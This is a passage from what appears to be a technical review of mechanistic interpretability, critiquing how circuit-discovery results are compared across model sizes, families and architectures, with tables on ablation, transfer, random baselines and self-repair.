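Tigges and colleagues also counted the nodes in the smallest circuit that reached 80% of each model's performance. The correlation between model size and node count was 0.6 for gendered pronouns, 0.72 for both indirect objects and subject-verb agreement, and 0.9 for choosing a later year. They think larger models spread each role over more heads.

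These correlations are weak evidence of a trend. The range studied includes only six Pythia models, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The smallest indirect object circuit came from Pythia-70m, which doesn't learn the task. The number of available nodes also rises from 54 in Pythia-70m to 1,056 in Pythia-2.8b, so a larger circuit can still be a smaller share of the model.

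### Roles in other families

All the Pythia models share their training data and most of their design, so Tigges and colleagues could not tell whether their results would hold for other models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Every word in the prompts was a single token in all three models. Xu selected groups of attention heads by where they attend, replaced each group's output with its average, and recorded how often the model's top prediction was still the correct name. The table gives the change in this rate, in percentage points.

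| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group matters most in each model. Xu concludes that the same method for finding circuits works across model families, but the circuits it finds differ. The related paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) draws the same conclusion for tasks that combine several steps.

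Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. OLMoE gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but the right name is its top prediction on only 58.6%, because words that aren't names often score higher. Ablating its S-inhibition heads barely changes the top prediction but cuts the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, so by logit difference these heads matter in OLMoE too.

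Redundancy explains another part of the difference. Ablating Pythia's name-movers alone slightly improves its answers, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowers its logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. The table therefore shows that the effect of removing one group of heads doesn't carry over between model families, but not that the models lack a common algorithm. Establishing that would require path patching in all three models.

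Xu's prompts may also be unusual. GPT-2 Small ranks the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of them, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it did so on 99.3% of theirs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also reports near-perfect performance, measured by logit difference.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many attention heads had to be ablated to reduce a model's performance by 80%. For recalling facts that every model in a family knows, the count was 135, 50 and 93 heads in three Pythia models of increasing size, and one head in each of three Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributes the gap to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe.

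In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer for both factual recall and indirect objects, while the control heads came from other layers. This is another reason for doubt, because a first-layer head that nearly every task depends on would give the same result without being part of a circuit specific to either task. Ablating the head and measuring performance on unrelated text would help determine whether its role is task-specific or general.

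A model can succeed at a task without having components in the expected roles. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained a one-layer model with two heads to solve a fixed-template version of indirect object identification perfectly. The model adds the two heads' outputs together and has no chain of steps like GPT-2 Small's. Someone who searched it for S-inhibition heads could wrongly conclude that it has no circuit.

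### Places defined by the task

Looking for attention-head roles makes no sense in a model without attention heads. Many alternatives to attention keep a fixed-size memory, or *state*, and update it at each token instead of accessing all the earlier tokens. State-space models such as Mamba are the best known of these.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, compared a Transformer with six alternative architectures on associative recall. In this task, the model sees pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and must give the value paired with it. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. The task itself defines three places to intervene: the key (the first C), the value (the 3) and the query (the last C).

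The researchers replaced the key with another token, which removes the information needed to answer. They then restored the original hidden vector at one of the three places, at the input to the second layer, and measured the probability of the right answer. The place where restoring works shows where the information is by then:

- At the value, the first layer has stored the key alongside its value, and the second layer can look it up. This two-step method is *induction*.
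- At the query, the first layer has already retrieved the answer.
- At the key, the information hasn't moved, and the second layer still has to do the retrieval.

The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for models with a width of 256 that had seen 32 pairs.

| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
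| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The Transformer and Based store the pairs by induction. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, the answer is present at the query after one layer. BaseConv and H3 hardly learn the task, so the gap between their original and corrupted scores is too small to reveal a mechanism.

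Accuracy can't distinguish these methods, because both produce the same output token. This was clearer in a second task, where the documents are generated from a grammar, and a key can be several tokens away from its value. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task, including the Transformer, but Mamba and the Transformer again used different methods.

The measurement works for all seven architectures because every model produces one vector per token between layers, the task determines which tokens matter, and the intact and corrupted runs set the ends of the scale. It doesn't depend on heads, edges or a learned alignment map. Arora and colleagues also trained all the models themselves, with the same vocabulary and data. Pretrained models from different developers would differ in tokenization, and a researcher would have to choose which layers to compare.

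Layer boundaries can also mark different stages of computation in different architectures. Each Mamba layer begins with a short convolution, which mixes a token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. By intervening on this convolution, the researchers found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the first layer's convolution had already moved the key's information to the next key in the sequence. They count this as induction too, because the model first associates the pair and then retrieves it. The earlier test missed this because both steps happen inside one layer. Detecting them required intervening on the convolution, which the Transformer doesn't have, so the finer test is harder to apply across architectures.

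### Matching models on state size

The differences between recurrent models might also reflect how much memory each has. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) gave several one-layer models a state of the same size, 1,024 numbers, and about 29,000 parameters, then changed one ingredient at a time.

Adding a short convolution had the largest effect. With 32 pairs to remember, it raised the accuracy of a DeltaNet variant from 0.52 to 0.98 and that of a Mamba-2 model from 0.15 to 0.59. It also made the choice of rule for updating the state matter much less, since two rules that scored 0.65 and 0.39 without a convolution scored 0.99 and 0.96 with one. A comparison of Mamba with a recurrent model that has no convolution may therefore mostly measure the effect of the convolution.

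The size of the effect depends on training. With a better learning rate, the DeltaNet variant reached 0.87 without a convolution, but the Mamba-2 model never exceeded 0.17. A researcher who used one learning rate for both would overestimate how much the DeltaNet variant needs a convolution.

Transformers can't be matched on state size, because their memory grows with the length of the text. Boesch and Wee also had no valid Transformer to compare at this width, because its heads would have been too small. At a width of 128, every recurrent model solved every version of the recall task, so comparing accuracy at that size would have shown no differences.

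### Training a map between two models

The remaining option is to learn which components correspond. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* starts with an importance score for every head and MLP block in a smaller model. It multiplies this list of scores by a matrix W to predict the importance of every node in a larger model, then squashes each prediction into a mask value m between 0 and 1. The larger model runs with each node's activation set to a blend:

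activation = m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation

Training adjusts W to minimise

KL divergence from the clean output + λ × average mask value

As with other learned masks, λ sets the balance between reproducing the model's behaviour and keeping few nodes. The method does not use a known circuit in the larger model.

The table compares the resulting circuits with those that an attribution method finds directly in the larger model. For the transfer column, the researchers trained W on every task except the one they tested. Both columns give CPR averaged over six tasks for Llama and five for Qwen. A ranking that recovers nothing has a CPR of 0.25.

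| Models | Nodes | Direct CPR | Transfer CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 528 to 700 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 528 to 1,056 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 700 to 1,056 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 360 to 364 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | 360 to 612 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B | 364 to 612 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

Transfer beats the direct method only in the first pair, where the direct circuits are poor. The paper attributes the weaker results in the other pairs to larger gaps in scale and less compatible architectures. Graph size can't be the whole explanation, because transfer barely works between the first two Qwen models, which have almost the same number of nodes. The paper also suggests that Qwen's attribution scores may be noisier.

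A good transfer score could mean that the two models have corresponding parts, or that training found a good circuit in the larger model with little contribution from the smaller one. When researchers train and test W on a single task, the score can't distinguish between these explanations. If the source scores barely change during training, a suitable W can turn even meaningless source scores into any target scores, so W works like an ordinary learned mask.

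The paper addresses this with three controls for the first Llama pair. One shuffles the smaller model's scores after training, another shuffles the columns of W, and a third maps layers by relative depth without training.

| CPR | Indirect object | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to an unseen task | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
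| Source scores shuffled | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Columns of W shuffled | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Relative depth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On most tasks, shuffling the source scores removes most of the gain, so a trained W usually needs the right input. The exception is easy science questions, where shuffled scores still reach 0.40 and keep two thirds of the gain over 0.25. Much of that result therefore comes from nodes that W scores highly regardless of the smaller model's scores.

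Most of the unseen tasks also resemble tasks used in training. When subtraction is the test task, the training tasks include addition, and when one set of science questions is the test task, they include the other. The multiple-choice task has the same format as both science sets. Only the indirect object task has no similar task in training, and its transfer score is just 0.03 above the shuffled control.

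Replacing W with a small neural network, a more flexible map, raised the average CPR from 0.38 to 0.50 when the training and test tasks were the same, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on unseen tasks. The network learned the training tasks' circuits better but learned a less general correspondence. As with alignment maps for IIA, a high score is less informative when the map is more flexible.

Shuffling the source scores *before* training would be a stricter control. If a W trained on shuffled scores did as well as one trained on the real scores, the smaller model's circuit would be unnecessary for the prediction. Another test would be to give a trained W the source scores for a different task. The results so far are good evidence that the smaller Llama models' scores help to predict useful nodes in larger ones, but weak evidence that individual heads correspond across models.

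### When the route depends on the input

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses a few MLPs, called experts, for each token. According to *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), the top ten models with a disclosed architecture on the ranking site Artificial Analysis all used this design. The attention heads still run on every token, so circuits made only of heads remain well defined. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found four induction heads in OLMoE, and ablating them on ordinary text reduced correct predictions 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads in the same layers.

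Including the experts makes the graph harder to define. Suppose a model has 16 layers, each with 16 heads and 64 experts, and 8 of the experts in each layer run for any token. Under the counting rules used for GPT-2 Small, the graph has 101,273 edges if each layer's experts form one node and 1,094,657 if every expert is a node. The larger graph includes every possible route, but only 164,609 of its edges, or 15%, are active at any one token.

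In mixture-of-experts models, averaging effects over prompts changes how methods rank edges. An expert that runs on one prompt in ten and changes the logit difference by 1.0 each time has an average effect of 0.1, so it ranks below a component that always runs and has an effect of 0.2. A circuit for the whole dataset can therefore leave out an expert that is decisive on some prompts. If the clean and corrupted prompts use different experts, the researcher must also decide what value to give an expert that didn't run.

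In a mixture-of-experts model, an edge into the experts changes both what the experts compute and which ones run. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, separated these effects in Qwen3.6 and Gemma4. They replaced experts at up to three layers and compared the measured change in logit difference with predictions from gradients and second derivatives. When later layers could switch experts, the average prediction error was 0.055 in Qwen and 0.122 in Gemma. With the later choices fixed, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014, while the average effect kept more than 90% of its size.

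Sampling the gradient at 20 points instead of 5 hardly helped, because the output can jump when one expert replaces another, and gradients don't reflect that jump. EAP-IG also averages gradients over a few points, so it probably has the same weakness. Its circuits could look worse in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense model only because its estimates are worse there. Treating each layer's experts as one node and testing the circuit both with free routing and with fixed routing would make the comparison fairer.

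Free routing can also raise a score when an ablation happens to redirect a token to a better set of experts, which could hide the damage the ablation does elsewhere. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, studied four mixture-of-experts models and found that on the difficult tokens in a chain of reasoning, other sets of the same size would have predicted the next token better than the set the router chose.

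Single experts may not be the right unit either. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* found that individual experts respond to unrelated concepts, but that the sequence of experts across layers distinguishes, for example, different grammatical uses of a colon. Ordinary circuits consist of nodes and edges, so they can't include such a sequence as a single unit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports early work on graphs that trace the influence of individual neurons inside experts. In some layers, every neuron from the routed experts dropped out of the graph, and the paper has not yet established whether those experts matter less or the graph is badly defined.

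Hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent or convolutional layers, have a fixed graph, but its size depends on what counts as a node. A 24-layer Transformer with 16 heads per layer has 231,877 edges. If three in every four attention layers become recurrent, and each recurrent layer counts as one node with one input, the total falls to 21,394. A budget of 1% then allows 214 edges instead of 2,319. Arora and colleagues compared Based, a hybrid of convolution and linear attention, with a Transformer without deciding what counts as a node, because they intervened on tokens between layers and did not need to count edges.

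## Random baselines, repeated runs and models with known circuits

Two models can get different scores because they work differently, because the researcher happened to sample different prompts, or because the circuit search can return different circuits on different runs. Random circuits, repeated searches and models with a known circuit help to separate these causes. Self-repair is harder to control for. Later parts of a model make up for an ablated part, and the strength of this effect seems to vary with model size.

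### Statistical tests for a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two are synthetic, meaning that the algorithm was written directly into the model's weights. The other four come from trained transformers: the IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year in GPT-2 Small, and circuits for continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and completing Python documentation in smaller models. The tests are strict:

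- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should each have about an even chance of scoring higher. The circuit fails if the data show that it wins on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of prompts.
- Independence: once the researcher ablates the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. If the two still vary together, the rest of the model holds information about the task.
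- Minimality: every edge should matter more than an edge that does nothing. To estimate the effect of a useless edge, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its edges, and repeat this thousands of times. An edge is unnecessary if the data show that removing it does not outdo 90% of these random removals.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
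| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The minimality failures mean that two published circuits can differ in size because one contains more unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the later-year circuit without making either less faithful.

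A circuit passes these tests when the data don't show a fault, and faults are harder to detect with a small sample, so a model tested on 50 prompts could pass where one tested on 1,000 fails. The researchers did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault, so anyone comparing results between models should at least use the same number of prompts.

Ablating each of the four trained circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But for IOI and the later-year task, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, though not under zero ablation. The empty circuit, where the whole model is ablated, is therefore not always the worst case, and the damage from ablating a circuit is a poor measure of how much of the behaviour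 it accounts for.

### Rank among random circuits

A circuit passes a more lenient test if it is closer to the full model than 90% of random circuits. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits at each size, building each from random paths between the model's input and output.

Such a rank has advantages for comparing models. It can be computed without an empty circuit. Doubling a model's logits doubles every circuit's distance from the full model, so the order stays the same. A narrow gap between the full model and the empty circuit can inflate a faithfulness ratio, but it affects all circuits in that model alike. The random circuits also come from the same graph, which partly corrects for the graph's size.

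However, almost any sensible circuit ranks first against random circuits of its own size. The IOI and later-year circuits beat even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 30%. If a circuit beats all 100 random circuits, we can say with 95% confidence that it beats at least 97% of random circuits. Two models whose circuits both beat all 100 are tied, even if one circuit has a faithfulness of 0.5 and the other 0.95. A same-size rank is thus a fairer pass mark than raw faithfulness, but it can't measure how much better one good circuit is than another.

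Reporting the size at which random circuits perform as well as the real one would avoid the ceiling, but it favours large circuits. Suppose a random circuit does well only if it contains the entire real one, and it includes each edge with a probability of 90%. It then contains a 20-edge circuit 12% of the time and a 200-edge circuit less than once in a billion draws. Shi and colleagues plot the probability of containing the real circuit next to the rank. The comparison distinguishes the induction and Python circuits, which have similar ranks, and suggests that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal.

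Another option is to divide the circuit's score by the score of random circuits. In *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) did this for circuits of whole nodes in six models. The table gives their results on IOI.

| Model | Faithfulness | Score as a multiple of random circuits' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 3.4 |
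| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | undefined |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 3.2 |

Faithfulness is similar across these models, but random circuits reach about 83% of the discovered circuit's score in Gemma-2 and only 14% in Llama-3.2. A faithfulness of 1.00 is therefore much weaker evidence in Gemma-2 than in Llama-3.2.

The multiple of a discovered circuit's faithfulness over that of random circuits is unreliable. It is undefined when random circuits score zero or less, which happened in Qwen on IOI and in all six models on the later-year task. Because it divides raw logit differences, a constant bias towards the right answer also pulls it towards 1. Subtracting the empty circuit's score from both numbers would remove the bias but bring the denominator closer to zero. Reporting the two faithfulness scores side by side is safer than dividing them. For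 area scores, the random value is already well known, at about 0.25 for CPR.

### Repeating the search

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and test how much it changes with the sample. They measure overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on every sample, for three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. The average index was 0.561, at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrases.

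Some of this variation comes from the model and some from the method. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean.

Circuits varied more in Llama than in GPT-2 Small, and the researchers conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. Circuit size could also explain the difference. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.71, while replacing 100 edges in a 1,000-edge circuit lowers it only to 0.82. The paper's tentative threshold for a stable circuit, an average index of 0.8, is therefore much harder for small circuits to meet. Those IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on about 70–80% of prompts,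 so their instability is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that match the model well.

Circuits also overlap by chance. If two circuits each keep a fraction p of the edges, chosen at random, their expected Jaccard index is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 for 1% of the edges and 0.33 for 50%.

Even if a search finds the same circuit every time, that circuit may not be the only valid one. In toy models small enough to list every candidate, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier paper led by Méloux, found that several different circuits, and several different alignments with an algorithm, can meet the usual criteria at once. The same seems to happen in larger models. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges with error rates of 20% and 19%, but the circuits had only three edges in common. In GPT-2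 Small, Seth and colleagues found an IOI circuit with a faithfulness of 0.89 whose top 15 nodes include none of the attention heads in the standard account. When Makou and colleagues repeated their extractions, they also got different edges that worked equally well.

It follows that low overlap between two models is evidence of different mechanisms only if repeated searches within each model overlap much more.

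### Overlap and size in a dense and a sparse model

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) show how a small technical choice can create apparent agreement between models. They trained transformers to predict steps of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One model was dense, and another had 75% of its weights set to zero. Both had 8 layers of 128 heads, so their graphs matched.

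The researchers ranked heads by their number of connections in the circuit and compared the top ten in the two models. The Jaccard index was 0.666, or about eight shared heads. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by listing order, which is the same in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and the connection counts were unchanged. Two random sets of ten heads would score about 0.005.

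The low figure doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, because there is no reason to expect heads with the same index to play the same role unless the models began training from the same random weights.

Another of their comparisons ignores head numbers and groups connections by layer, by the type of component at each end, and by whether those components also appear in the circuits for simpler proofs. The ten highest-scoring groups in the two models had an index of 0.163. Groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores had 0.155, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.32). The models may still share some structure that the test was too weak to detect. At the other sparsity levels, overlap was above the random average.

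The random baseline can also be high. Repeated extractions from one model had an index of 0.78–0.80, only slightly above the 0.75–0.77 that random groups scored at 75% sparsity, so the high index is weak evidence of repeatability. The order of the groups, however, agreed more than chance would predict.

As a further check, Sheng and Fu scored individual weights with a method that was adapted from EAP-IG and produced no ties at the cut-off. Head overlap was 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 expected by chance. Ablating the selected weights still raised the loss more than ablating random weights in 16 of 18 cases. A method can therefore find important parts in each of two models even when those parts overlap little more than expected by chance.

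Rankings by circuit size were much more robust. The researchers trained models further with reinforcement learning, starting from three different checkpoints, and compared the share of possible nodes that the resulting circuits included. Merging or separating the query and key nodes changed this share by at most 0.024 at the main setting and never changed the order of the three conditions. For a more compact kind of circuit without query or key nodes, repeating the extraction changed the share by at most 0.010 and left the order the same.

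This result is reassuring for anyone choosing between merged and separate inputs, but the three conditions had the same architecture. It doesn't cover models with different numbers of heads, or a pair in which only one model shares keys among heads. One comparison also reversed in 23% of resamples. The order of the conditions changed when the researchers raised the allowed circuit loss from 0.04 to 0.08, although merged and separate inputs still gave the same order.

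In Sheng and Fu's models that began from a checkpoint trained on the full curriculum, 16–34% of the nodes in circuits for combined proofs did not appear in the circuits for the simpler proofs involved, compared with at most 5% in the other conditions. Their best evidence about what these extra nodes do comes from ablating them in the sparse model. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

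### One task, several circuits

A circuit also depends on which prompts represent the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the rule that determines the answer. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the edges in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, then tested it on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on a related variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the sampling noise.

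Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In one task, the model reads what each box contains and must then name the object in a given box. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Edge overlap poorly predicted which pairs transferred. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer. All three are far above the 0.03 expected for random circuits of this size. Rai and colleagues therefore rely mainly on transfer.

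A circuit can have high faithfulness even when the dataset involves more than one mechanism. The researchers mixed addition problems with the box questions and searched for a single circuit in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. In contrast, the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

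A fixed limit of 5% of edges may make it easier for such mixtures of mechanisms to occur in large models, because it allows more edges. By the edge formula, the limit is about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 Small and 80,000 in Llama-3.1 8B.

The choice of variants can also change which model looks most consistent. Over all the pairs tested in each model, 39% transferred both ways in Llama, 30% in GPT-2 Small and 23% in Qwen. But the researchers tested GPT-2 Small only on IOI and sequence completion. On those two tasks, five of ten pairs transferred both ways in Qwen, four in Llama and three in GPT-2 Small. Ten overlapping pairs are too few to rank the models, but they show that an overall rate can depend on which tasks are included.

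### How models compensate for ablation

A model can repair ablation damage in several ways. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy example to distinguish two of them. In erasure, a later part subtracts whatever an earlier part wrote. In true self-repair, the later part supplies the missing value only when the earlier part is ablated. Ablating the earlier part leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only the second model has a backup.

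Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured repair by ablating a head and comparing the fall in the right answer's logit with the head's direct effect, the amount the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found repair on ordinary text after ablating single heads in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens.

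Part of the effect comes from the way a transformer rescales the residual stream before computing the logits. It divides the stream by its overall size, and ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. In the head they examined most closely, the amplification occurred on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on another text, and on 100% under zero ablation, which is another reason to avoid zero ablation.

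Partial erasure also contributes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that all self-repair is of this passive kind. On a true-or-false task, it found that the compensation follows an approximately linear rule whose slope can be predicted from the model's weights. On this view, replacing activations with zeros, averages or resampled values differs only in dose. If this holds more widely, the same type of ablation may give two models different doses.

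### Repair and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that repair varies with size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), they ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task in six Pythia models. This removed a direct contribution of about 0.8 from each model's logit difference, and they measured how far the difference actually fell. A negative fall means the model's preference for the right name grew.

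| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models repair all the damage, while the three larger ones repair less than half. The drop is abrupt and falls between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The number of attention heads also rises from 384 to 1,024 between those sizes, so parameter count may not be the cause.

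Some of the repair comes from heads that normally lower the score of the right name. When the retrieval heads fail, these suppression heads have less to suppress. Suppression normally removes an amount equal to about 25% of the logit difference in Pythia-410M but only 5% in Pythia-12B, so the larger model can recover less this way. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot in the middle layers and correct this in later layers, but they have not tested this by intervening during training.

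Backup heads still exist in the larger models. Stopping selected backup heads in the 12B model from responding increased the damage by another 0.30, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07, possibly because some heads counteract others.

The evidence covers one task and one trained model of each size. The researchers also used zero ablation, which strengthens the rescaling effect. In a second family, OPT, suppression heads likewise released less in larger models. When the researchers reduced the precision of the retrieval heads' weights, the share of the damage that reached the output increased with model size, from 41% in the smallest model to 98% in the largest.

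If one model compensates for ablations more than another, comparisons of their circuits would be biased in predictable ways. ACDC tests edges one at a time, so if Pythia-410M compensated more than Pythia-12B, equally important edges could fall below the threshold only in the smaller model, making the larger model's circuit look bigger. Testing one component at a time can also miss backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* could rank eight of these heads in GPT-2 Small near the top only after removing the three main name-movers.

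Testing a whole circuit is less vulnerable, because the researcher also ablates any backup heads outside it. But omitting the suppression heads from the circuit would still affect the two Pythia models differently. If the circuit reproduced everything else, ablation removed the suppression entirely, and the empty circuit scored 0, faithfulness would be about 1.25 in the 410M model and 1.05 in the 12B model.

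Differences between families are less clear. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and ablated the heads that favour prior knowledge over what the image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when all these heads were ablated together did not change when any one of them was ablated alone. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The paper attributes the gap to architecture, but the models also differ in size and training. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, a second search after removing the main circuit found no compact backup in any of four models, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many edges.

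A researcher can check for unequal repair between the two models by removing a direct contribution that is the same share of each model's logit difference, then reporting how much of that loss reaches the output.

### Models with a planted circuit

All these checks compare one uncertain measurement with another. A model with a known circuit provides an external standard. Shi and colleagues tested two synthetic circuits, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of x's in it. Both come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The correct circuit follows from the program, although Miller and colleagues found that it still depends on the type of ablation.

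Compiled weights don't look like trained ones, so in *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train ordinary transformers to contain a chosen circuit. During training, they run interchange interventions on selected nodes and penalise the model whenever its output differs from the circuit's output under the same intervention. They also train the model so that nodes outside the circuit don't affect the output. The resulting models keep the circuit of the original Tracr program but are more realistic than compiled models. The method also works for larger circuits such as IOI.

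The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues includes one model with a known circuit. It scores a method by the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and a random ranking scored 0.44. Random rankings average 0.5, so the 0.44 suggests chance alone can move the score by several hundredths. The best method clearly beats chance, but it still ranks a wrong edge above a right one about a fifth of the time. This result doesn't show whether the error rate would be the same in a wider or deeper model.

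### The missing calibration experiment

The same technique could test whether a metric is comparable between models. A researcher would build the same algorithm into transformers that differ in one respect at a time: width, depth, heads per layer, shared or separate keys, or MLP blocks after or parallel to attention. Training several copies of each would show how much scores vary between runs. Because the algorithm is the same in every model, a consistent difference in score would be an artifact of the metric, the search or the graph.

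Some of the artifacts follow from graph size. With separate query, key and value inputs, a planted circuit of 30 edges is 6.3% of the graph in a model with 4 layers of 4 heads and 0.45% in one with 8 layers of 8 heads. If the circuit has no effect until all its edges are included, even a perfect ranking of edges gets a CMD of 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.00 in the larger. The experiment would show how much more the scores differ with real search methods.

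It would also need a contrasting case, with different algorithms planted in models of the same shape, because a metric that gives every model the same score is useless. Makou and colleagues ran a small check of this kind. They trained transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the circuit search detected the difference. For IIA, a planted variable would test whether a map finds a variable that is present, complementing the untrained model's test for false positives.

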